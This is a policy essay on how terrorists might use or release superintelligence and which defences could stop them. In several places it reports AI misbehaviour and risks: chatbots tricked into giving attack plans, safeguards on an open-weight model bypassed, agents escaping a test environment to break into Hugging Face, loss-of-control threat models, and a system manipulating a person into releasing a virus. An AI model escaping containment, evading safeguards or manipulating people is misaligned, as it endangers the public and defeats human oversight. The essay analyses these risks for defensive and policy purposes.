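An obedient superintelligence is only as safe as its least responsible holder. If one government has the only copy, terrorists must steal it or persuade an insider to help them, but with a million copies, a few will probably reach people who want to kill. The number of copies may therefore matter more than how careful the original developer is.

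**It refuses harmful orders.** A terrorist would gain little from a superintelligence that reliably refused to help with violence. Current models do not refuse reliably, and government testers got attack plans from all four chatbots they tried in 2026. A superintelligence might be much harder to fool, since it could notice that a series of innocent-looking questions was part of a plot. But its refusals would also have to withstand tampering, since they would stop protecting people if someone stole a copy and retrained it to obey.

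A developer could try to build a system that resisted any attempt to change its values. That would make it harder for terrorists who stole the system to alter them, but also harder for the developer to fix a dangerous mistake in those values.

A superintelligence that nobody controls would be useless to terrorists as a weapon. A group that wants prisoners released or an army withdrawn must be able to stop the violence once its demands are met, and nobody could promise to call off a system that doesn't follow orders. Cook and colleagues discuss AI as an "independent entity" separately from terrorists' use of AI. If a system killed people because they were in its way, most definitions of terrorism would also exclude those killings, because the system would not be trying to frighten an audience.

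Someone who wanted general destruction might release a superintelligence anyway. Kallenborn and Ackerman explain that even one with a harmless goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, could destroy humanity. It might try to acquire unlimited resources for its calculations and treat people as a threat or as raw material. The person who released it would not need to give it a violent goal or understand its plans.

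Very few people have a reason to release an uncontrolled superintelligence. Even among those drawn to ideologies of total destruction, many want something to survive, such as the rest of nature or a chosen few, and an uncontrolled system might spare neither. Someone who wants to end all suffering could not rule out that the system would create more. Releasing it would appeal mainly to people who do not care what comes afterwards, or who wrongly believe that the system is on their side. The second group could be larger, because people often overestimate how much others share their beliefs.

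### Three pathways to destroying humanity

Kallenborn and Ackerman use "existential harm" to mean human extinction or the global collapse of civilisation. Their 2023 paper describes three ways terrorists could cause it, and superintelligence could play a part in each.

| Pathway | What the terrorists do | Possible part of a superintelligence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Use a weapon that could end civilisation, or provoke states into using theirs | It is the weapon, or helps to make one | Extraordinary skill and resources |
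| Sabotage of protective measures | Stop people from preventing a disaster that is already on its way | Terrorists remove its safeguards | The timing must be right |
| Systemic harm | Carry out an ordinary attack that leaves the world less safe | A government rushes it into use in response | A long chain of events must follow |

A direct attack is the hardest because a few people would need a weapon with effects vastly beyond their own strength. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biotechnology is the only existing field that might give terrorists such a weapon of their own. Even if a terrorist group had a nuclear bomb, it could not get enough bombs to threaten humanity, though it might try to start a war between states that have many.

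Sabotage may take no more skill than an ordinary bombing, but it works only at certain moments. Governments can hold another climate summit if terrorists disrupt one, but they may not get a second chance to deflect an approaching asteroid if terrorists delay the mission. Similarly, removing a superintelligence's safeguards matters most when the system is already powerful enough to do great harm and nobody has time to restore them.

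Terrorists could cause systemic harm without wanting to destroy humanity. A group might cause a limited outbreak of disease, and a frightened government might respond by banning research that scientists later need against a natural pandemic. Kallenborn and Ackerman also imagine a state that hastily removes the safeguards from a superintelligence it sends to hunt down a terrorist group, which might never have used AI itself.

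They conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm, "at least in the near to medium term". A direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of even a state-sponsored group, and the other two pathways would take a lot of luck. They call this assessment preliminary and warn that advances in AI could lower the barriers considerably.

### Does the 2023 judgement still hold?

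Part of Kallenborn and Ackerman's assessment has held up. They put the immediate risk from a terrorist superintelligence at zero because no such system existed, and the strongest public models of December 2026 still fall short even of human-level AI. They also wrote that the risk would depend on whether making a superintelligence took a massive data centre or only a laptop. So far, the leading models have needed massive data centres. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the computing clusters used to train them may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. No terrorist group could assemble such a cluster unnoticed, but a radicalised employee of an AI company might be able to use an existing one.

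The argument that terrorists lack the necessary expertise is weaker now that Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give meaningful help with known biological or chemical weapons. But known weapons are far less destructive than one that could end civilisation. Any disease would have natural limits on its spread, and doctors and governments would respond to it. Even the best models still misjudge which new scientific ideas will work.

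AI agents also weaken Kallenborn and Ackerman's most comforting point, that mass destruction takes a group, although agents cannot yet do the physical work.

The phrase "near to medium term" has no dates attached, so the judgement is hard to test. If progress is as fast as Amodei thinks it could be, superintelligence could arrive within what most people would call the medium term, and a judgement based on its absence would no longer hold. The conclusion still looks sound for December 2026, but it now depends more on how few people have the motive and on nobody having built a superintelligence, and less on terrorists' lack of skill.

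### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

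His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common household materials. Scientists who discovered the method could not persuade colleagues to stop similar research without explaining why, and explaining would spread the secret. Once it was out, governments could not confiscate every ordinary object that a bomb-maker might need. In reality, a nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

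The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable system exists for solving global problems when countries' vital interests conflict.
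- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

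A superintelligence would be close to what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, if anyone could copy an obedient one or release an uncontrolled one. The danger would then depend on the few people willing to destroy civilisation, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide. Kallenborn and Ackerman are nearly certain only that there are "at least a handful".

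The risk is much lower with a handful of people willing to devastate civilisation than with 8,000, but modest changes in the number make little difference. Suppose everyone has access to a dangerous technology, and the number of willing users needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. With 8,000 willing people, the chance of devastation is about 78%. If a programme against extremism halves that number, the chance falls only to 72%. With five willing people, it is about 14%. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%.

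Bostrom also finds the usual remedies inadequate. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die, and censorship cannot stop someone else from making the same discovery. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones helps, but not where protection remains much harder than destruction. In that case, he thinks the only general solution is extremely effective policing, combined with strong global governance for dangers that states create.

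Bostrom describes what such policing could look like. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would examine the recordings as they arrive, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, but adds that this doesn't mean they are unimportant.

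Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign that an uncritical approach to security can lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance". This is a strong objection to the remedy, but it doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, since a world could be vulnerable even if every remedy were terrible.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković disputes Bostrom's urn metaphor. Inventions build on earlier ones, so researchers could map possible technologies and identify the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Steering research away from those branches would reduce the need for surveillance. But a terrorist could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies, which brings back the dilemma of Bostrom's scientists. A map of human inventions might also miss whatever a superintelligence would discover.

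Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. This "Ye Wenjie effect" is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and invites aliens to invade. A novel is not evidence that repression produces many people like her. If Bostrom's reasoning about numbers is right, even doubling the apocalyptic residual would add only a little to the risk, provided the surveillance worked. If it failed, the world would face more potential attackers as well as the repression.

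### Keeping it from rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seizing control of AI, keep dangerous systems away from rogue actors, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies.

The best-known part is a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect rivals to sabotage its project, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but warns of escalation. An advanced AI project might use so many AI systems to fix its own weaknesses that cyberattacks stopped working. Rivals could then threaten it only with missiles, which could lead to nuclear war.

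This kind of deterrence would do little against terrorists. A group with a stolen copy might have no data centre that anyone could find, and people who want general destruction do not fear retaliation. Protection from them therefore depends on the plan's second part, nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous systems from spreading. Toner lists its three measures: tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain powerful models, and building safeguards into the models.

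Toner accepts that misuse could be catastrophic but thinks indefinite nonproliferation would fail. The best model is very expensive to train, but the cost of matching its abilities then falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear nonproliferation required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, but AI has no physical bottleneck that would last as long.

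Toner would instead have society prepare its defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first dangerous model and its wide availability. She supports limited delays to lengthen it. Her objection applies less to the first superintelligence, which would probably need one of the world's largest computing clusters. Governments can watch a few huge clusters much more easily than millions of laptops. But if the cost then fell as it has for earlier models, the same problem would return with far more dangerous models.

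Governments that compete over AI still have some reason to cooperate on keeping it from terrorists. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Kyle Chan proposes shared safety guidelines so that terrorists cannot simply turn to the country whose models have the weakest safeguards. Michael O'Hanlon agrees with much of this but points out that work done on computers and in biology laboratories is harder to monitor than other weapons work, which needs large, distinctive sites. An agreement could also break down at the worst time, because a state that expected to win a race to superintelligence might not want inspectors.

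### Would defenders have it first?

The most hopeful reply to these fears is that states and large companies would almost certainly have a superintelligence before any terrorist group did, because they have the money, chips and scientists. They could use it to repair software, detect plots and develop vaccines, and by the time terrorists had a comparable system, the defenders might have a better one.

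*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) examines when such a lead would help. A more capable model can often counter a weaker one, but this advantage may disappear when a field reaches a performance ceiling, where further ability brings no improvement, as in noughts and crosses. If an older model could already design the best possible attack, a newer model would give defenders no better knowledge of attacks. The outcome would then depend on whether the activity naturally favours attack or defence.

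Attackers can keep an advantage over defenders even if AI capabilities have no upper limit. A very capable protein model might still fail to find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed. Greater intelligence helps with both tasks, but finding the cure can still be harder because the poison only has to damage one important process in the body, whereas the cure has to stop that damage without causing more.

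Defenders also have to succeed in many places. Suppose terrorists attack 10,000 computer networks once each, and each network has a 99.99% chance of resisting. The chance that they all resist is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If a superintelligence raised each network's chance to 99.9999%, the chance that they all resist would be about 99%. Better defence can therefore overcome the attacker's advantage in numbers, but only if every network installs it. A superintelligence could write a perfect software repair in seconds, but some owners would still take months to install it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that effective defence often takes more resources and coordination than attack.

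Computer security may nevertheless favour defenders in the long run, because they can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. Biology looks worse for defenders, because even if a superintelligence designed a vaccine on the first day of an outbreak, people would still have to manufacture, test and deliver it while the disease spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. That is only one study, and stockpiles or better disease monitoring could change the balance.

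A single verdict on whether attack or defence is winning would not be very useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) shows that the balance can refer to the likelihood of attacks, the damage they do or the effort they take, and recommends asking how AI changes that balance. For terrorism, defence can be ahead by one of these measures and behind by another. A defensive superintelligence might stop 99 out of 100 plots but do nothing to limit the damage from the one it missed. That would be an excellent result if the plots were bombings, but it might be disastrous if the missed plot released a contagious disease.

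Some strategists want to speed up defensive technology so that powerful AI can spread safely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that this "may be hopeless" if some future technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. Defences would have to work in every field where one successful attack could be catastrophic, because terrorists could choose the most weakly defended one.

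A head start also helps defenders only if they use it before terrorists catch up. An owner might keep a superintelligence secret, use it for commercial work or worry more about a rival state than about terrorists. Toner thinks that using the best models for defence is a useful part of adaptation but does not expect it to be enough by itself.

### Danger from the owners and from the system

The more completely a defender could stop terrorists, the more power it would have over everyone else. A superintelligence able to detect every plot could also detect every strike, protest or rival political party. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists power grabs by AI companies as a problem that researchers need to solve. It also suggests reducing the danger from surveillance by having AI monitors watch for serious threats and then wiping their memories. This could protect privacy from a curious police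 officer, but it would protect much less against the monitors' owner, who could change what they looked for.

Terrorists could cause lasting harm without using a superintelligence if their attacks made such a concentration of power easier to justify. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how governments might adopt total surveillance out of genuine fear, and how authoritarians might later take over the surveillance system.

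The system itself could also become the main danger. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to escape human control and lacks only a catalyst. That catalyst could be a terrorist removing the system's safeguards, a government giving it wider powers after an attack, or an ordinary technical fault. Once a system is in that state, preventing terrorism removes only one possible cause of disaster.

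A superintelligence might even use a person to carry out a terrorist attack. O'Hanlon reports the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's worry that such a system could manipulate a rogue person into making and releasing an exceptionally lethal virus. The person would do the physical work that the system could not, and might believe the plan was his own. Investigators who traced the attack only to him would miss the system's role.

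The main danger from a superintelligence could be terrorists, its owners or the system itself, depending on whether anyone can control it and how many people can get a copy. If a few owners securely hold a superintelligence that obeys them, they are a greater danger than terrorists because they already have capabilities that terrorists lack. If nobody can control it, the system itself is the main danger, whoever built it. Terrorists remain the main danger if many people can get a copy that obeys them or that they can alter to obey.

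Terrorists could also be the central problem before superintelligence arrives, if weaker models become widely available and good enough to help make mass-casualty weapons before anyone has a strong defence. A superintelligence that arrived soon afterwards might provide that defence, but terrorists would not need one to attack in the meantime.

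## How fast do dangerous capabilities spread, and what can slow them?

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model from one of a few leading companies. Terrorists can then use the company's own product, wait for the price to fall, download an open-weight model that has caught up, or get a stolen copy. Toner's "adaptation buffer", the time defenders have to prepare, lasts only until the first of these routes opens.

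### Public access and falling prices

Terrorists can use a company's own product as soon as it is released. Boko Haram's AI units opened accounts with ordinary chatbots, and GAO's testers got attack plans from the four most popular ones. This route gives terrorists the strongest models on sale, but the provider can monitor how they use them.

Some tasks are still expensive even for people with access, but they won't be for long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026), Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

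| Fall per year | Cost now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 |
| 10-fold | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 13-fold | $10,000 | $770 | $59 |

The 13-fold figure is an average. Prices fall at a rate of about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The newest abilities, including the most worrying ones, therefore get cheaper fastest. Roodman and Bye suggest this happens because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it.

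These estimates come from tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, so they may not apply to the work that goes into an attack. A lack of money also seldom stops a terrorist group. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest network cost only $168.

Lower prices increase the threat by allowing more attempts. Suppose a plotter has $10,000, each attempt costs $10,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and the price falls 13-fold each year. After one year, the same money buys 13 attempts, with a 12% chance that at least one succeeds. After two years, it buys 169 attempts, with an 82% chance. This applies much better to cyberattacks than to bombings, because the price of explosives does not fall 13-fold every year.

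### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A company's safeguards can therefore keep an ability out of terrorists' hands for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

The newest estimate is that open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

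Most other estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier are longer. Epoch AI lists several on its page *Open-weight models*, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives Epoch AI's figure for hacking skills. Two government comparisons are AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

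| Source | General ability | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | – |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | – | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | – | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | – |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones | – |

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that the shortest estimates understate how far open-weight models lag. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the questions, without making it equally good at other tasks. But AISI found that the cyber gap was between six and ten months in 2025 and had since narrowed. Lee and Barry later estimated a longer gap, but they measured it differently, so their estimate does not show that the gap has widened again.

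A lone plotter may have to wait longer than these figures imply, because the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A group could avoid the wait by renting a larger machine, but that would leave a customer record.

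The ability to build sophisticated cyberattack tools has already spread in this way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build such tools from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind five months later. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

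Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to draw attention to a rival's weak safeguards. Other evidence partly supports its account. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on widely used software for about $1,000 each. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's file because of the cyber risk. But the same article suggests that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. It cites a joint American and British test in July, in which an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. This is good evidence that a model can score high on general tests without being equally good at hacking, but it is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which is a different model.

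The same caution applies to biology, where the stakes are higher. By Raschka's measure, Amazon Ergo has reached the general level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give meaningful help with known biological or chemical weapons. Ergo might still know much less about biology, for example if Amazon left dangerous material out of its training data, and AISI warns against inferring other abilities from AISI's cyber results. But it is no longer safe to assume that only closed models could give meaningful help with these weapons.

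Open release also brings large benefits. A hospital or a law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so no confidential data goes to an AI company. Users can adapt the model, and no provider can change it or take it away. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the model's weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava plants on a phone with no signal.

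Mozilla has championed open software for decades and is not neutral, but these projects could not easily switch to a closed model. They also don't need a model that can break into computer networks. A government could therefore leave most open-weight models alone and worry only about the few most capable ones. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

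### Theft and copying

Someone who steals a closed model's weights immediately gets its newest abilities and can alter its safeguards, as with any open-weight model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might try to steal weights. It also describes five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that might stop the most capable states.

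Few terrorist groups have the skill to steal a model from a leading AI company, so security well below the highest level should stop most of them. An employee who sympathised with a group would be harder to stop. A state or criminal gang could also steal a model and then lose control of the copy, giving terrorists access to a model they could not have stolen themselves.

AI agents are making theft easier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had to direct that attack. Security that can stop today's terrorists may fail if they have agents that capable.

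A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the file, by training its own model on the first one's answers, a method called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai had built GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, partly through distillation from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion remains unproven. If the suspicion is right, securing the file protects a model less than it seems to, because every customer can see the model's answers.

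### Which defences work at which level?

The usual defences do little to stop terrorists using narrow AI. Translation and voice-cloning tools are already widely available, many work offline, and they cannot distinguish an Islamic State sermon from any other text. For more capable systems, the table gives a rough judgement of whether each defence would work against terrorists. The last two columns rest on argument because they cover systems that do not exist, so defences against them cannot be tested.

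| Defence | Current models | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Partly, on closed models | Partly, on closed models | Only if nobody can fool or alter it |
| Monitoring and bans | Partly, on closed models | Better, if AI does the monitoring | Doubtful |
| Verified access | Yes, for some months | Yes, until others catch up | Only with very few users |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, if the tests are good | Less reliably | Only if set well in advance |
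| Security against theft | Yes, against most groups | Harder, because thieves have AI too | Essential, but may not hold |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Yes, for known dangers | Yes, but weaker for new designs | Doubtful |

**Refusals** stop careless and half-hearted users, but a patient one can try again, as GAO showed. Anthropic's comparison with GLM-5.3 suggests that developers can, with effort, make refusals much harder to get around, but only while they control the model. A human-level AI might recognise more plots, but it would also give far more help to anyone who got past its refusals, so the same failure rate would do more damage.

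**Monitoring and bans** can stop misuse that refusals miss, because a provider can review everything an account has asked. They work badly against someone who asks a few ordinary questions and then stops. With a superintelligence, human reviewers might read the whole conversation and still not understand what the plan in it would do.

**Verified access** gives defenders a head start. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The restriction did not stop the ability from spreading, since GLM-5.3 arrived five months later, but it gave the software's owners that time to make repairs. Anthropic now offers Fable to the public and vets users of Mythos. Vetting can also fail, because it judges people by their employer and record, and the army scientist whom the FBI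 blamed for the anthrax letters might well have passed.

**Capability thresholds** commit a company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of danger. They do not keep anyone out by themselves, and they depend on tests that detect the danger in time. Anthropic already finds it hard to judge whether a model has reached its higher biological threshold. A threshold also binds only the company that sets it, so terrorists can choose a model from a company that has none.

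**Security against theft** matters more as models improve, because a single leak does more harm and nobody can reverse it. For a superintelligence, every other defence on the list would depend on preventing theft.

**Gene-synthesis screening** controls a material rather than a model. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer took advice from a closed model, a stolen one or a textbook, so screening still works after an open-weight model matches the closed ones. That makes it one of the most useful defences against a beginner with a very good AI tutor.

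But screening has gaps. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders voluntarily, and a plotter needs only one seller that doesn't screen. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft, reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. After updates, the software caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Defenders can repair such a gap, but they have to keep doing so as design tools improve. Screening also doesn't protect against explosives, guns or cyberattacks.

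### What the law requires

The United States has few laws on this subject. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) describes the main proposal, a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year for six years, publish the unclassified part, and share information with state and local police. The committee approved the bill by 21 votes to none in September 2025 and records that the full House passed it that November. It had not become law by August 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

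The bill is modest. It would require a study of the threat, cost less than $500,000 over five years, and place no duties on AI companies. The required analysis covers only propaganda and recruitment, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A department that followed this list strictly could leave out a group that used a chatbot to plan a raid or repair a rifle, the kind of use for which Juelich found the most evidence.

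President Trump issued an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026 and a national security memorandum three days later. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that the memorandum is meant to get security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, secure it and defend against threats that AI makes possible. Such documents direct federal agencies, and a later president can revoke them. Congress may also act. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Senator Hassan, who takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January, plans early hearings on AI risks.

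Governments could also apply export controls to dangerous models. Heath's GNET article *Closing the Gap* (2026) notes that such controls briefly covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Heath found no public case of a government using its powers over exports to terrorists to restrict a model. Export controls can delay the sale of a closed model abroad, but they cannot remove the copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

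The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The stricter duties also apply to open-weight models. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

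These powers are strongest before release, because fining a developer does not remove the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The code of practice that explains the duties lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks but, according to Heath, does not list terrorism. The code would clearly cover a terrorist's use of AI to build a biological weapon, but it might not cover using AI to plan a shooting.

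### Ordinary terrorism or catastrophe first?

Heath finds the same gap in companies' own rules. The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind forbid terrorists from using their products. But none of the companies' main risk frameworks treats terrorism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists among the people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This matters because the frameworks, unlike the usage policies, set out what a company must test before release.

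Heath wants regular tests by terrorism specialists, permanent staff working on terrorism in government AI institutes, and a channel through which companies and governments could share signs of misuse. War on the Rocks makes a similar case for giving AI companies more intelligence about threats. An industry body such as the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism could run such a channel. Most large technology companies have joined the forum, and it already has a working group on terrorist misuse of AI products (GIFCT, 2025). Heath runs an AI safety start-up and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he might profit if companies took his advice.

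In Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst argues that companies should weigh how likely a threat is as well as how large. He compares the 2013 Boston Marathon attack, in which he counts five deaths, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help with. He wants companies to give conventional weapons about as much attention as unconventional ones.

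The comparison is less conclusive than it looks. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training and bought their materials, some of which governments have since made harder to get. Better advice would not have given the Boston bombers everything they lacked. But the argument holds even if better advice has only a modest effect, because conventional attacks are common.

Those who put catastrophe first can answer by comparing expected deaths. Terrorism killed 5,582 people in 2025. If AI made all of it 10% deadlier, about 560 more people would die each year. AI would add the same number of expected deaths if it raised the yearly probability of an attack that killed a million people by about one in 1,800. Someone who thinks AI has raised that probability by more than that has reason to start with biology. Amodei, for instance, worries most about biology because an attack could be so destructive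 and so hard to defend against.

Defenders of current priorities also point out that advice on knives and rifles is easy to find, so refusing to give it may achieve very little while annoying hunters, novelists and students of history. Expert help with a biological weapon is scarce, so withholding it may accomplish much more. A society can also recover from a bombing and tighten its rules afterwards, but it might not get that chance after a pandemic.

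Nobody can measure a probability of one in 1,800 a year for something that has never happened, so the arithmetic cannot settle the dispute. The practical argument is better, but it only justifies refusing fewer questions about rifles than about viruses. It is not a reason to skip tests for conventional attack planning, or to hire virologists but nobody who knows how armed groups work. These measures cost little compared with what leading companies spend on a new model. Companies can therefore accept most of what Heath and Brobst ask for and still keep their strictest safeguards for biology.

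### AI in counterterrorism

Police, intelligence agencies and technology companies use AI too. Its clearest benefit is in sorting more material than people could review, such as online videos, seized phones or reports in many languages. Facebook said in 2017 that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material it removed, it had found 99% before any user reported it. That figure covers only what Facebook removed, and nobody knows how much it missed.

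Companies also share a database of digital fingerprints of known terrorist material, so that each can recognise what another has already found. Heath warns that this method was designed to detect copies. AI can keep generating new propaganda, which has no fingerprint in the database until someone finds it and adds it. The database also does not record signs that someone is misusing a model.

Finding propaganda is much easier than finding people who are about to attack, because propaganda is common and attackers are very rare. Suppose an AI system examines the messages of 100 million people, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack, and flags 99% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else.

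| | Plotters | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Number flagged | 990 | About 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 1,000 people flagged by the "99% accurate" system is a plotter. If engineers cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the system would still flag about ten innocent people for every plotter. No real system is known to predict terrorist violence nearly this well. There are few past attackers to train on, and they differ greatly from one another.

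The same tool works much better when investigators already have grounds for suspicion. If they examined 10,000 people linked to a violent network, 100 of whom were planning attacks, it would flag 99 plotters and 99 others, so half the alarms would be right. AI is therefore far more useful for following a lead than for searching a whole population, and it intrudes on far fewer people when used that way.

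Supporters of wider searches can reply that an alarm might prompt a second automatic check rather than an arrest, and that this check would clear most of the innocent. A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and a novelist who writes about bombings may look suspicious to both. Whatever the checks conclude, someone has still stored and examined the private messages of 100 million people.

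Even errors in classifying videos can do harm. Software can misclassify evidence of a war crime as a celebration of one. In 2017 YouTube's new automatic system for finding extremist material removed thousands of videos that Syrian activists had posted to document atrocities.

Conversations with chatbots raise the same issues, because people tell chatbots things they would not post in public. Brobst wants companies to help the authorities identify accounts used for illicit activity, even when the conversations themselves break no rule. This might have helped in cases where a company noticed a dangerous user and told no one. But it would also let companies report people for asking lawful questions, and if the search were broad, most of those people would be harmless. A rule limiting reports to specific and credible threats would miss some plotters but spare many more innocent users.

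The power may also be used for other purposes. Heath notes that Russia and Sri Lanka have restricted major technology platforms over alleged misinformation about terrorist attacks or support for extremism. A government that wants to silence critics can call them extremists, and an AI system would search for them as efficiently as for anyone else.

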